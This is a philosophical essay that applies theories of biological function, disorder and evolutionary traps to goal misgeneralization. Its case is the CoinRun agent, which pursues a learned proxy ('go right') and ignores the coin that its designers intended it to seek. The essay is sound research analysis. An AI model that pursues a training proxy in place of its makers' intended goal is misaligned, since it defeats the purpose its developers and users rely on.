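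Millikan compares people who find this absurd to people who mistake fool's gold for gold. They know what the word "gold" means, but the thing in front of them only has the marks by which they usually recognize gold. Similarly, the double has all the marks of purpose but no purpose. She adds that these marks are completely reliable in the real world, because nothing nearly as complex as a human body has ever existed without the kind of history that gives its parts functions. Litmus paper likewise reliably turns red in acid, though acidity is not defined by turning litmus red.

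The comparison shows that Millikan's position is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that function has a hidden nature as gold does. Her better argument is that anything with a function must be able to fail at it, and she sees nothing that could make any state of the double a failure. If its heart stopped, the double would die, but that alone wouldn't make the stopping a failure. Boorse could answer that the heart had fallen below the typical performance of human hearts. Millikan would then ask why human hearts are the right comparison for something that merely resembles one, which is Kingma's question about the reference class.

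### All the mice but Amos

Millikan also argues that normal conditions can't be average ones. Any statement of what a thing tends to do leaves some conditions unstated. Her desk lamp lights when she presses the switch, but not if it is unplugged, under water or at 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit. A mouse tends to get away from a cat, but not without oxygen, or just after swallowing cyanide. Philosophers often cover such exceptions by saying that the mouse flees "under normal conditions", and she asks what that means. It can't mean the conditions in which the mouse works properly, if working properly is what they are trying to define.

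"Normal conditions" may mean average conditions, but the average depends on what is counted. The average over the universe is nearly empty space at close to absolute zero, and conditions on Earth vary enormously with place and period. The natural fix is to count only the conditions that mice are in, but then what is normal for one mouse depends on where the others are. Millikan imagines that someone throws every mouse except one, Amos, into outer space. The average mouse is now in a vacuum, so the list of what Amos tends to do under normal conditions would have to change, and the main item left would presumably be exploding, even though nothing has happened to Amos, who is still on the ground among the cats.

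She also rejects defining normal conditions as the best possible ones, since for Amos those would include a world without cats and a drug against ageing in his water. She turns instead to history, and suggests that normal conditions must be something like the ones in which mice have lived in the past "or better, found themselves when their dispositions actually aided survival". A statistician could still accept the first half of that suggestion, but averages over all mice can't capture the second, because it leaves out the mice whose behaviour did them no good.

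### Averages over a long history

The philosopher Karen Neander objected to Boorse's statistical account on the grounds that if typical performance sets the standard, a disease that strikes enough people stops being a disease. Garson's *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function* describes Boorse's 2002 reply. Boorse argued that what is typical of a species must be judged over a period that includes the present and extends back more than "a lifetime or two", perhaps millennia.

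This handles the case of Amos. Suppose the stretch is W years long, the mouse population was steady, and conditions changed t years ago. The new conditions then make up t/W of the record. After 1,000 years on Earth, one day in space makes up less than three millionths of the record, so Amos's normal conditions still include air.

But if a change lasts, its share of the record grows, reaching half after W/2 years. That is 500 years for a window of 1,000 and 50 years for a window of 100, and nothing in the statistics determines which window to use. Garson mentions radiation poisoning in frogs and toads as a real disorder that can affect a whole population. If it went on long enough, the poisoned animals would become typical. Boorse had already allowed for some such cases in 1977 by extending his definition of disease to cover limits on functional ability that environmental agents cause, even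 if everyone has them. His example was lung irritation from polluted air.

Boorse also turned the question of timing against his opponents. When soot blackened the trees in industrial areas, dark moths became better camouflaged than pale ones. Boorse asked how long it takes, on a theory like Millikan's, before the pale moths' colour is no longer for camouflage. *Evolution, dysfunction and disease* accepts that there is no sharp answer and replies that biological change is gradual. That seems fair, but Boorse can give the same reply, so neither side can use the other's vague time limits as a decisive objection.

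Other defenders of non-selective theories try to avoid averaging over a long period. Kraemer's 2013 statistical theory lets a trait keep its function through generations that give it no occasion to perform it, provided that it would typically have done so if the occasion had arisen. Dong and Piccinini identify a trait's functions with what it does when it contributes to the organism's goals. Fertilization therefore counts as a function of sperm, because when sperm contribute to reproduction at all, they nearly always do so by fertilizing an ovum. This view is close to Millikan's, which also sets the failures aside. Dong and Piccinini say that to find a trait's functions one must observe it under appropriate conditions, which "of course" exclude pandemics. Without an account of what makes conditions appropriate, this is the vague appeal to normal conditions that Millikan criticized.

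Hundertmark poses a dilemma for defenders of the statistical account. If a trait can have a function that no instance of it ever performs, then wombs have the function of releasing eggs, since it would help if they did. If some instances must perform the function, then a disorder that affected every instance would still abolish the function.

Garson thinks that Boorse's use of a long average undermines two of his main arguments. Boorse had claimed that biologists can talk about functions without referring to history, but on his own theory they refer to it whenever they call a contribution typical. He had also appealed to imaginary creatures without ancestors, such as lions that spring into existence all at once. If there had never been any lions before, there would be no record of what is typical of lions, so the parts of these lions would have no functions on Boorse's theory either. The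 parts of your accidental double may still have functions, because Boorse defines the reference class partly by functional design. If a human design is enough to make the double human, its heart can be judged against the record of human hearts. Millikan would deny that it is enough, since she thinks a mouse must be born of mice.

Garson does not conclude that the two kinds of theory are the same. Boorse uses the past as a record of how often things happened, whereas for Millikan the past has to explain why the item exists. But once the past is part of the standard, the statistical account no longer always treats identical networks alike. Two CoinRun agents could in principle have identical weights even though one trained on levels with the coin at the end and the other on levels with the coin in random places. A coin halfway along the level would be improbable under the first agent's training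 distribution and ordinary under the second's, so the same screen would be deviant for one agent and typical for the other. An evaluator could reach the same verdict for both by using a single distribution, such as the levels on which people will use the agents, but would then have to justify that choice by something other than how the agents were trained.

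## The case that sound components met abnormal conditions

A defender of the CoinRun agent can avoid choosing a distribution by using Millikan's standard. Her Normal conditions depend on why the agent's moves succeeded in training, however often it met a particular kind of screen. No one seems to have applied them to goal misgeneralization in print, so this argument is a reconstruction. It also assumes that training can give functions to parts of a network.

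### From the training levels to the moved coin

*Toward an Evolutionary Taxonomy of Treatable Conditions* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1999) sets out what an investigator needs to know before deciding whether a human mental mechanism works as it should: which mechanism it is, what problem it evolved to solve, and how its features solved that problem in ancestral conditions. These requirements also apply to the agent.

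The mechanism, here called the steering component, is whatever in the actor turns the screen image into moves that take the character right and over obstacles. Langosco and colleagues didn't isolate it, and it may be spread across many units, but its effect is clear because the character kept going right, even through the end wall.

During training, those moves ended with the character touching the coin, which brought a reward, and gradient descent then made similar moves more probable. The steering component has its present form because earlier versions got the character to the coin by moving it to the right. One can argue about whether its function is to reach the coin or to move the character right, but either way it did in the test levels what had worked in training.

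Going right led to the coin only because the coin lay where a character going right would run into it. Any explanation of the agent's rewards must include this fact, so it is a Normal condition for the steering component. Every level also had a wall behind the coin, but a character running right would have touched the coin without it, so the wall is not a Normal condition for this component.

The wall probably does matter for the critic. Langosco and colleagues computed attribution maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most influence the critic's estimate, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. If the critic predicted reward by responding to the wall, its predictions were correct because the coin was next to the wall. Two components of one network can therefore have different Normal conditions.

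Moving the coin to a random place usually removes the steering component's condition, but some coins still lie in the character's way. *CoinRun* (2023) reran the experiment, and the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck, since it didn't seek out the coin. These figures are roughly what one would expect from an agent that collects the coin only when its path happens to lead there.

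The agent's weights are the same in training and test levels, so nothing in the agent broke between training and testing. An opponent may say that the steering component was defective all along because it never responded to coins. The defender can answer that responding to them would have earned almost nothing extra in training. Relying on a proxy can even be the better design. Langosco and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when they trained on a proxy for it.

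Another agent's ability to succeed in the same levels is also weak evidence that the standard agent was defective. *CoinRun* describes an agent called ACE that kept learning in levels where the coin had been moved, though it received no information about reward there. ACE went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. But Millikan points out that different designs need different conditions to achieve the same thing. A bat can locate a silent mosquito in the dark and a person can't, but that doesn't mean human eyes and ears are defective.

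Her washing machine example is the closest to the CoinRun case. Someone puts the soap in the tub instead of the dispenser, and the rising suds trip the water cut-off before the tub is full. In every successful wash, the switch had been tripped by water. It responded to the suds in the same way, so replacing it would not fix the problem.

### Beetles, mantids and evolutionary traps

Many cases with this structure occur in animals. In September 1981, at Dongara in Western Australia, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found male jewel beetles trying to mate with beer bottles. Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* explains that males of this species fly a metre or two above the ground looking for the large, flightless females.

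Gwynne and Rentz then placed four bottles side by side on open ground where passing males could see them. According to KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013), two of the bottles attracted beetles within 30 minutes, and six males mounted bottles in total. None left unless the researchers displaced it, and one stayed on while ants bit its genitals. In *Beetles on the Bottle*, Gwynne and Rentz (1983) suggested that the males responded to the colour of the glass and to the light reflected by its small bumps. Beer was not the attraction, since the bottles had long been dry and the males didn't gather at the spout, according to WGBH's 2013 version of the KUNC article.

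Six beetles on four bottles can't establish which of these features mattered. But the case is easy to describe in Millikan's terms. Males that approached large, glossy, brown objects left descendants because those objects were females. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patch of scrub holds 50 females and nothing else that looks like one. Then

P(female | looks like a female) = 50 / 50 = 1

If people leave 150 bottles there, the probability falls to 50 / 200 = 0.25. The males still respond in the same way to what they see, and only the link between that look and a female has weakened. Similarly, the probability of finding the coin at the right-hand end in CoinRun was 1 in training and much lower after the coin was moved.

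Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, proposed the general name "evolutionary trap" for such cases. In a trap, a cue that organisms use to make a decision no longer goes with its usual outcome, typically because people have suddenly altered the surroundings. If the decision is about where to live, it is called an ecological trap. A trap can drive a population to extinction if numbers fall too low before the animals adapt.

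Even if the beetles merely took what was on offer, traps can also make animals pass over a better option, as the agent did when it ran past a coin in plain view. Robertson and Blumstein (2019) describe severe traps in which the worst choices carry the cues that used to go with the best ones, so animals prefer the behaviour that does them most harm. The agent in the game of keys and chests did something similar when it chased the pictures of keys in its inventory and left chests unopened.

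The cue is uncertain in the beetle study, but a more recent study of praying mantises identifies it. Some tree-dwelling mantises carry a nematomorph, a parasitic worm that lives in water for part of its life. Infected mantises jump into water because they are drawn to the horizontally polarized light it reflects. *A potential evolutionary trap for the extended phenotype of a nematomorph parasite* reports that the degree of polarization is a reliable sign of water that lasts all year, where the worm won't dry out. In behavioural tests, infected mantises were attracted to more strongly polarized light, and in field experiments they jumped into the pools that reflected it. Asphalt roads polarize light to nearly the same degree, and infected mantises walked on them more often than on cement roads.

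This study shows that the cue was reliable in natural surroundings, that it governs the behaviour, and that the new object displays it. It also shows that one has to specify whose function is meant. Jumping into a pond helps the worm reproduce and presumably harms the mantid. Permanent water, which the asphalt lacks, is therefore a Normal condition for the worm's mechanism because of the worm's reproduction, not because of the mantid's interests.

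The theory of traps attributes the harm to the broken link between cue and outcome, without assuming any fault in the animal. That supports the claim that a sound mechanism can produce persistent, skilful and ruinous behaviour. It can't settle the whole case, because nobody designed jewel beetles to find females, so a beetle can't fail to do what its makers intended.

### Whether a mismatch is a disorder

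Biologists use the term "trap" almost only for other species, such as seabirds that can't tell plastic from plankton. For people the usual term is "mismatch", as *Evolution of the polycrisis* points out. In medicine, mismatch raises the practical question of whether someone has a disorder if their mechanisms are sound but do badly in modern surroundings.

In Jerome Wakefield's influential definition, a disorder is a harmful dysfunction. The condition must be harmful by the standards of the person's society and result from an inner mechanism that can't do what natural selection shaped it to do. A pure mismatch is therefore not a disorder under this definition, however harmful it is. Cosmides and Tooby accept the definition but don't think it can settle who should get treatment. They propose a wider class of treatable conditions, including any that someone reasonably wants to change and knows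 how to change. They give the appetite for sweets as an example of a mechanism that works properly but can still harm the person who has it.

The right remedy depends on which kind of case it is. Doctors used to give iron routinely to people with anaemia. But many bacteria need iron to multiply, and the body withholds it during some infections. Doctors who mistook the low iron for a fault therefore sometimes made the infection worse.

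Engineers can likewise decide that an AI agent that runs past coins is unfit for use, and retrain it, without believing that any part of it malfunctioned. So saying that the components are sound doesn't imply that the agent is safe.

Critics of Wakefield think his definition leaves out too much. In *The Developmental Plasticity Challenge to Wakefield's View*, Garson considers the hypothesis that severe depression may be an adaptation that now does badly, because men who lost heart in ancestral fights gave in and survived, while those who didn't were killed. If so, Wakefield's definition would exclude severe depression from the disorders, which Garson finds hard to believe of a condition that can lead to suicide attempts. His argument doesn't need the hypothesis to be true. If it is even possible for a disorder to be a mismatch between an adaptation and present conditions, a definition that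 rules this out must be wrong.

Garson's own variant is closer to machine learning. *Daphnia* are tiny crustaceans that grow a tough, helmet-shaped head if they develop near predators, which they detect chemically. The helmet makes them hard to swallow, but it slows them down, takes extra food to maintain, and is largely irreversible. If the predators later disappear, the *Daphnia* still have the helmet's disadvantages but no longer benefit from its protection. Garson calls this a developmental mismatch and holds that the animal was just unlucky and nothing went wrong inside it.

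The CoinRun agent resembles a helmeted *Daphnia* more than a beetle, because it acquired its habits in the surroundings where it developed and could not change them afterwards. The beetle inherited its response from ancestors that lived without bottles. The comparison with *Daphnia* is imperfect, because *Daphnia* evolved a mechanism for developing one of two body forms, each suited to some waters. Training by gradient descent involves no such pair of designs and only strengthens whatever behavior brings reward in the training levels.

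Wakefield has two possible replies to Garson. He can deny that these people have a disorder, or he can insist that they have a dysfunction after all. His team has some evidence about how clinicians use the word "disorder". They gave graduate students in mental health descriptions of a teenager with symptoms of conduct disorder, such as aggression. The students tended to say that there was no disorder when the symptoms were useful in the teenager's present life, for instance as a response to abuse at home, and that there was one when nothing suggested that the symptoms were useful. The experiment does not settle the disputed case because, as Garson objects, neither description was of a mismatch, in which symptoms that used to help no longer do.

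Matthewson and Griffiths (2017), in *Biological Criteria of Disease*, distinguish four ways things can go wrong for an organism in purely biological terms. One of their examples is the male glow-worm, which finds females by their light but often fails in towns because even dim street lighting interferes. Fagerberg and Garson, in *Proper Functions are Proximal Functions*, reply that the glow-worm is not ill. If it were, they argue, an airline passenger frightened by a film would be ill too, because fear evolved partly to get people away from danger and the seat belt stops the passenger from running away.

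Much of this disagreement is about the words "disorder" and "wrong". The glow-worm is clearly doing badly, even though its eyes are clearly as good as those of glow-worms in the countryside. A defender of the CoinRun agent needs only the second kind of judgment, that a component is sound, and most parties to the medical dispute would grant it.

### Restoring the missing condition

If failures under abnormal conditions don't count against a component, it may seem that one can excuse any failure. For example, a deaf ear would "hear" if someone wired a microphone to the auditory nerve. Millikan recognizes this problem, remarking that "surely anything can be made to effect anything" if one adds special enough circumstances.

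Her theory limits which circumstances one may add. They have to belong to the explanation of how the component's ancestors succeeded, and no ear in history succeeded with the help of a microphone. The test that tells a deaf ear from a sperm with no ovum nearby therefore works for the agent as well. Put back the missing condition without altering the component, and see whether it performs its function again. Write w for the agent's weights and C for a coin that lies where going right leads to it:

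- With w and C, the agent gets the coin.
- With w and without C, it usually misses.
- With w and C restored, it gets the coin again.

The CoinRun agent passes the test, since it still does well in levels with the coin at the end. Suppose a disk error scrambles some of the weights, and the character starts falling into pits. Putting the coin back at the end won't help, so the damaged agent fails the test and its failure counts as a malfunction. Abnormal conditions therefore don't explain every failure.

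This diagnosis also predicts which coins the agent will collect. If the missing condition is that the coin lies in the character's way, the agent should still collect coins that happen to lie there and miss most others. The results in *CoinRun* fit this prediction. If the agent had missed coins directly in its path, we would have needed a different diagnosis.

The test is nevertheless easier for networks to pass than for animals. *A Domino Theory of Disease* (Fagerberg, 2024) describes a fish out of water, whose brain soon works badly for lack of oxygen. After a while, the lack of oxygen damages the tissue. Returning the fish to water then won't repair the brain, and the mismatch has become a dysfunction. A network with fixed weights can't deteriorate like this. If it did well in training, it will do well whenever someone restores the training conditions in full. Passing the test rules out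 later damage to the weights, but training may still have produced the wrong thing. The test is more demanding for an agent that keeps learning during use, because its time in abnormal conditions may have changed it.

Deciding which item's conditions to restore is also difficult. Wakefield discusses a gosling that hatches in front of a porcupine. Goslings form a lasting attachment to the first large moving object they see, which is nearly always their mother, so this one follows the porcupine. It will still look for the porcupine when placed next to its mother. Wakefield concludes that the gosling has a dysfunction, because it behaves badly even in its normal environment.

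Fagerberg and Garson ask which part of the gosling is supposed to be dysfunctional. The imprinting mechanism isn't, because it would have worked in its normal environment, with the gosling hatching in front of its mother. The stored image of the porcupine isn't either. The mechanism is meant to store an image of whatever the gosling first sees, and the image is meant to make the gosling follow what it depicts, which it does. They suspect that Wakefield's intuition depends on how badly things will go for the bird. Fewer people would feel that something inside it was broken if it had attached itself to a person who fed it and kept it safe.

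In CoinRun, training corresponds to imprinting and the steering component to the stored image. A coin halfway along a level is like the gosling's mother, because the agent was supposed to pursue it but goes elsewhere when it is present. Someone who shares Wakefield's intuition will say that the agent fails in the conditions it was meant for. The defender will answer that its makers had those conditions in mind, but that the conditions of the training levels explain the component's success. The restoration test can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which conditions to restore.

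Millikan allows that a component can fail without malfunctioning. Fagerberg and Garson would go further and deny that the steering component failed at anything. They hold that when something seems to fail without malfunctioning, its function has usually been misdescribed. On their view, an unplugged toaster is working as designed, because its function is to heat up when someone presses the lever *and* it has power. They admit that this makes it harder to tell whether something is working, because one has to know everything it is designed to be sensitive to, but they consider that a strength.

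The choice between these views makes little practical difference for CoinRun, since neither implies a malfunction. But the complaint about excuses is stronger against Fagerberg and Garson's version. If conditions can be written into the function itself, a defender could keep adding them until hardly anything counted as a failure. Fagerberg and Garson do allow for two kinds of failure, in which a toaster with power stays cold or one without power heats up. Millikan's version still seems safer for a defender, because it separates the component's function from the conditions it needs.

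### Where the chain breaks

Capability failures also occur in abnormal conditions. The agent that got stuck when Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down had relied on an upright view throughout training, and it would recover once they turned the view back. If "sound components in abnormal conditions" covers such cases too, it doesn't distinguish goal misgeneralization from capability failures.

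The defender should accept that it covers both. The difference may lie in where the missing condition enters the chain of causes that used to lead from the screen to the reward:

screen → detection of obstacles → choice of moves → travel to the right → contact with the coin → reward

Moving the coin breaks the link between travelling through the level and touching the coin, but every earlier step proceeds as it did in training. Blurring the picture until pits no longer showed would disrupt an early step. The agent couldn't detect a pit or choose a move to clear it, so the character would die or get stuck.

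This would explain why goal misgeneralization looks so competent. All the skilled steps come before the break, so the agent completes them but takes the character to the wrong place. When the break comes early, the later steps get little usable input, and the agent no longer behaves competently.

Fagerberg draws a similar distinction among mismatches. In a "fuel failure", a trait lacks something it needs to do even its most immediate job, as when lungs have no breathable air. In a "signal failure", the trait does its immediate job of responding to a cue, but the cue is abnormal and the response no longer brings its usual benefits. For example, a gosling may imprint on a fox.

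If we compare capability failure to fuel failure and goal misgeneralization to signal failure, the second comparison fits some cases better than others. It fits the agent that followed an expert partner through the coloured spheres well, because the partner's position was its cue and the anti-expert corrupted that cue. It also fits the critic, if the critic was responding to the wall. It fits the steering component less well. That component must respond to obstacles, but the obstacles were normal in the test levels, and "go right" may not be a response to any cue about the coin. If it isn't, the missing condition was something in the background, more like the good weather that bees need than the dance they follow.

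The first half has a problem too. The early layers still get what they need from an upside-down picture, so a unit that detects edges can go on detecting them. The failure starts in later layers, where a component that has always found the floor at the bottom of the picture now finds it at the top. That looks like a signal failure inside the network. Fagerberg describes the same thing in the body, where signals from an overactive vagus nerve make a healthy heart beat too slowly. Whether a failure is one of fuel or of signal can therefore depend on the size of the component being considered.

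The position of the break distinguishes the two kinds of failure better, though only as a matter of degree. A break just after the early layers spoils nearly everything the agent does, one in the middle might spoil some skills but not others, and one after the last move spoils only the result. One could test this account by recording one network's activity in the same levels, first with the coin moved and then with the picture blurred. Moving the coin should leave the activity that produces the agent's moves much as it was in training, while blurring the picture should disturb it. Trinh and colleagues found that their agents' internal state did not appear to represent the coin, which fits the first prediction.

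## The case that the agent was badly made

A critic can accept that nothing in the CoinRun agent broke after training and still argue that the agent was defective from the start. On this view, moving the coin only exposed a fault that the agent already had in every level it completed successfully.

The critic's best support comes from Millikan's own theory. A heart gets its function by descent from earlier hearts, but an item can also get a function from whatever produced it. Millikan calls the second kind a derived proper function.

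### Functions that come from a producer

A mechanism in a chameleon's skin rearranges the pigments to match whatever the animal is sitting on, which hides it from predators. If the chameleon sits on a surface unlike any that chameleons have sat on before, the pattern on its skin is new and has no ancestors to get a function from. Kingsbury explains in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan* that the mechanism that produced the pattern gives it the function of hiding the chameleon.

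Roloff gives exact conditions. In slightly simplified form, an item has the derived proper function F₂ if:

1. Its producer has two proper functions, F₁ (producing such an item) and F₂.
2. The producer performs F₂ by first performing F₁.
3. The producer made the item in a way that at least approximates the Normal way of performing F₁.

For the chameleon, F₁ is to produce a matching pattern and F₂ is to hide the animal. If the pigment mechanism had another job that didn't depend on making patterns, the second condition would prevent the pattern from inheriting it.

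The third condition requires only an approximation because products can be malformed. Kingsbury imagines a chameleon with green and brown blotches on a grey background. The pattern can hide the animal only by accident, but its function is still to hide it. Millikan needs this leeway for beliefs, which she treats as products of belief-forming mechanisms. As Roloff points out, if every belief had to be produced in a fully Normal way, there could be no false beliefs. Millikan doesn't define how close the approximation must be, and she accepts that there will be borderline cases when a producer partly fails.

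Roloff uses drugs such as nicotine and amphetamines to illustrate a sound producer in abnormal circumstances. Normally, the brain releases dopamine when a behaviour brings a reward, and the dopamine strengthens the connections behind that behaviour. The drugs cause the release without the reward, so the brain strengthens the connections that lead to taking more of them. Roloff argues that the strengthening mechanism isn't malfunctioning, any more than a coffee machine is broken because nobody has put coffee in it. The connections still have derived functions.

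Millikan applies the same idea to things people make. A function of an intention is to bring about what the person intends, and an artifact made to carry out that intention gets its function from it. The artifact has this function even if it has no ancestors and doesn't work. Her example is the brake that Christopher Robin makes for a train. He says, "It's a very good brake, but it hasn't worked yet." She thinks it does count as a brake, and that the joke is in calling it very good.

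### A malformed coin-seeker

Suppose that a team wants an agent that collects coins wherever they are. The team chooses levels and a reward, and runs the training program:

intention → levels and reward → training → agent → collected coins

The agent's function is to collect coins because that is what the team intended. But training will reliably produce a coin-seeker only if seeking the coin earns more reward than other ways of playing, which requires some levels where the coin isn't at the end. If the team supplies no such levels, the training program lacks a condition it needs to produce a coin-seeker reliably. It may follow its rules perfectly and still produce an agent without the structure a coin-seeker needs.

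Organs can develop wrongly in the same way. Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took around 1960, disturbed the conditions in which embryos were growing. Some of the children were born with very short arms, which stayed short after the drug was gone.

The experiments of Langosco and colleagues support the claim that the fault entered with the levels. Write T for the training procedure, L for levels with the coin always at the end, and L* for levels in which some coins are elsewhere:

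T(L) = w

T(L*) = w*

The same procedure and reward produced both agents, but the one with weights w* missed far fewer coins. The critic can now apply the restoration test to training instead of to the trained agent. Supplying the missing levels makes training produce a better agent. But after training, the agent with weights w ignores the coin in any level it is put in, even when it happens to run into one.

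To the critic, putting the coin back at the end of the level doesn't fix the agent, just as moving the blotched chameleon to a bush of the right colours hides the animal without fixing the skin that failed to match the rock.

### A program that adds instead of multiplying

It may seem odd to call an agent malformed when it did so well in training. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, have an example that helps to explain how this could be. A programmer wants a program that multiplies two whole numbers, x and y, but by mistake writes one that adds them. The mistake will go unnoticed if the programmer tests it only on pairs for which both operations give the same answer:

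x · y = x + y, which is equivalent to (x − 1)(y − 1) = 1

Suppose a program is meant to multiply two whole numbers but adds them instead. Its answer is correct only for 0 and 0, and for 2 and 2. Given 3 and 4, it returns 7 instead of 12. The CoinRun training levels were like a set of tests that contained only the pairs for which adding works. A critic would say that the program was already wrong when it returned 4 for 2 and 2.

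Floridi and colleagues disagree. They think we should judge this program by how well it adds, which it does perfectly. They say an artifact *dysfunctions* if it is less reliable or effective than we can justifiably expect things of its type to be. A starter motor with a few missing teeth dysfunctions because it sometimes fails to start the car when other motors of its type would. Copies of a program can't differ in this way unless the hardware is at fault, so a copy never dysfunctions, and the error is the designer's. They conclude that Millikan was wrong to think that every functional category can have defective members.

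By this standard, no copy of the CoinRun agent dysfunctions, since all copies would run past the coin equally often. Floridi and colleagues also describe *misfunction*, in which an artifact does its job but has a harmful and avoidable side effect, like a camera that takes good pictures but overheats. The agent doesn't misfunction either, because when it misses the coin, it fails to do its job.

Their example of a badly designed ballpoint pen fits better. If every pen of some model writes poorly, they would not say that any one pen dysfunctions, but they would also be reluctant to say that it functions properly, since it can't do what a pen is for. The critic says something similar about the agent, that it can be badly made without any copy of it malfunctioning.

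The pen also raises a problem for their verdict on the program. They judge the pen by how well it writes, which is what its makers wanted, but they judge the program by how well it adds, which is only what its maker happened to produce. If they judged the pen the way they judge the program, it would be a flawless example of something that hardly writes. Millikan's theory treats the pen and the program alike. Under it, the program is a multiplier that doesn't work, just as Christopher Robin's brake is a brake that doesn't work.

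Blaming the designer also assumes that someone decided what the program would do. De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reject this assumption even for ordinary software. Programs have become too complex for any technique to find every fault, and many people and tools help create and run them. A program can therefore go wrong without a hardware failure or a design error. A short note on their paper, Understanding Software's *Publication* (2025), adds that there is generally no single clear answer to what failed or who could have anticipated it.

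The assumption is weaker still for neural networks, because no one writes the weights. The CoinRun failure doesn't require any bug in the training program, because the team's levels didn't favor a coin-seeker over an agent that runs to the right. This differs from the case Floridi and colleagues describe, in which a compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code into instructions for the machine, is at fault if it mistranslates correct code. We can trace the CoinRun failure to the choice of levels only because researchers varied that choice and compared the results. For a system trained on a large part of the internet, it would be much harder to identify the mistaken choice.

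### Whose purpose counts

A defender of the agent will object that the critic judges it by what its designers wanted rather than by what training selected. What the designers hoped it would do on other levels had no effect on its weights.

Eaton (2020) gives the defender some support in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, arguing that it is a fatal mistake to make an artifact's function depend on its maker's intentions and proposing a historical account like Millikan's instead. But Millikan's own account lets artifacts derive functions from intentions, so adopting it doesn't rule out the critic's standard. The designers' purpose also had some influence on training. They rewarded the agent for touching the coin because they wanted it to collect coins. The reward matched their purpose, but the agent could succeed in the training levels without aiming for the coin.

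The defender has a better argument, based on what training itself is for. Millikan points out that an adding machine gives different answers but always does the same thing, which is to add the numbers entered. Learning can be general in the same way. Young sea otters learn to eat what their mothers eat, so some collect sea urchins and others abalones. An otter that learned to collect urchins isn't malformed just because it later ends up among abalones.

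If the job of gradient descent is similarly to produce an agent that earns a high reward in whatever training levels it is given, then it should have produced the CoinRun agent. The critic can reply that the team was using gradient descent to get a coin-seeker. Both may be right, because the agent may derive one function from the training procedure and another from the people who used it, and the two can conflict. In the same way, if a clerk types the wrong figures into an adding machine, the total is correct for those figures but wrong for the clerk's accounts.

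The critic must also say which of the makers' purposes counts. Langosco and colleagues were studying goal misgeneralization, so the agent served their research by missing the coin. The critic must mean the purpose they gave the agent within the game. In the maze where the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, even that purpose was unsettled. Engineers who build an agent for real use have a real purpose for it, but that purpose may be vague. If they never thought about coins halfway along a level, they may have had no definite intention about them.

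Philosophers also disagree about whether a maker's purpose is the same kind of thing as a biological function. Millikan thinks there is no theoretically interesting line between biological purposes and the purposes in people's intentions. *Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (2020) argues that there is one, and that the biological functions of the brain mechanisms behind intentions don't fully explain why intentions are purposeful. If Millikan is right, the critic and the defender are using one kind of standard but tracing it to different histories, whereas if the 2020 paper is right, they are using two kinds. Either way, the critic can ask whether the agent does what its makers wanted.

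The two verdicts on the agent are compatible if each side says which item it is judging and where the function comes from. Floridi and colleagues describe a gas oven that scorched the floor beneath it because the manufacturer had not installed an adequate heat shield. One can say both that every part of the oven was sound and that the oven was badly made. Similarly, the agent's steering component may do exactly what training selected it to do, while the agent as a whole lacks a part its makers needed to make it go to the coin.

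Once they have made this clear, the two sides agree that the agent will miss most misplaced coins and that adding such coins to the training levels would improve it. They may still disagree about whether to call the agent defective while it was succeeding in training, but no test of the agent would settle that.

A more substantial disagreement is about whether the defender's standard exists. The defender's argument depends on training giving the parts of a network functions of their own. If it doesn't, the steering component wasn't selected to do anything, so it can't have been doing its job when the agent ran past the coin. The critic's argument doesn't depend on such functions because it can rely on the makers' purpose.

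## Whether training gives network components functions

The steering component performed its function in the test levels only if it had a function. On Millikan's definition, an item gets a function of its own from ancestors that it copies. The CoinRun agent's components don't seem to have such ancestors, because training adjusted the weights of a single network without reproducing any part of it.

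Each training update adds a small correction to the old weights, so each version of the network is arguably a slightly altered copy of the last. But a stone also resembles its earlier self for a causal reason, and nobody calls today's stone a copy of yesterday's. Also, a program may overwrite the old weights or store the new ones elsewhere in memory, and it would be strange if components had functions in only one of those cases.

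Copying does happen at the scale of whole networks, when engineers train several and copy the file of the best one. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), a paper on whether the outputs of language models have meaning of their own, grants that such models arguably undergo selection to the same degree as other artefacts, since their makers choose among designs. Natural selection also copies whole animals, but over many generations and many combinations of traits, which separates useful traits from those that merely accompany them. An engineer who picks one network out of five keeps everything in it, useful or not.

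Anyone defending the agent therefore needs a theory on which a thing can get a function because its effects helped it last, even if it was never copied.

### Stabilization through feedback

Larry Wright proposed a theory of that kind in 1973. On his definition, F is a function of S if F is a consequence of S's being there and S is there because it does F. The definition doesn't mention copying, but it counts too many effects as functions. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons everyone who comes to fix it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function.

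In *Functions for Representation*, a chapter of a 2018 book, Nicholas Shea deals with such cases by listing the processes that count. An output F is a "stabilized function" of a system if one of these has systematically stabilized the production of F:

1. Producing F contributed directly to the evolutionary success of systems that produce it.
2. Producing F contributed, through learning, to the system's disposition to produce it.
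3. The system is an organism, and producing F contributed directly to its survival.

Only learning is relevant to the CoinRun agent. Shea's example is a person in an experiment who learns to press the F key when a certain picture appears, because doing so earns points that turn into money. The habit exists because it recently earned the person points, and we can explain it this way without explaining why people want money. Learned functions can even work against evolutionary ones. A rat that learns to press a lever to stimulate the reward centres of its own brain acquires a new function that doesn't help it survive.

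Millikan would derive the function of learned behaviour from that of the learning mechanism. Shea accepts this but points out that the resulting function is often vague. Classical conditioning, in which an animal comes to associate one stimulus with another, has the function of tracking something useful that correlates with patterns in the input. A new association inherits only that very general function until feedback on the behaviour it guides gives it a more specific one. The same problem would arise in a network whose components inherited their functions only from gradient descent. They would all have the function of raising reward, so a component that steers would have the same function as one that detects edges.

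Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, applies Shea's idea to artificial networks. He identifies five elements in any process of learning or selection that creates functions. In CoinRun, these are the network (whose features the process preserves or modifies), the game as its environment, the screens as inputs, the moves as outputs, and the reward as feedback. If the process stabilizes a feature because of an effect the feature has, then producing that effect is the feature's function.

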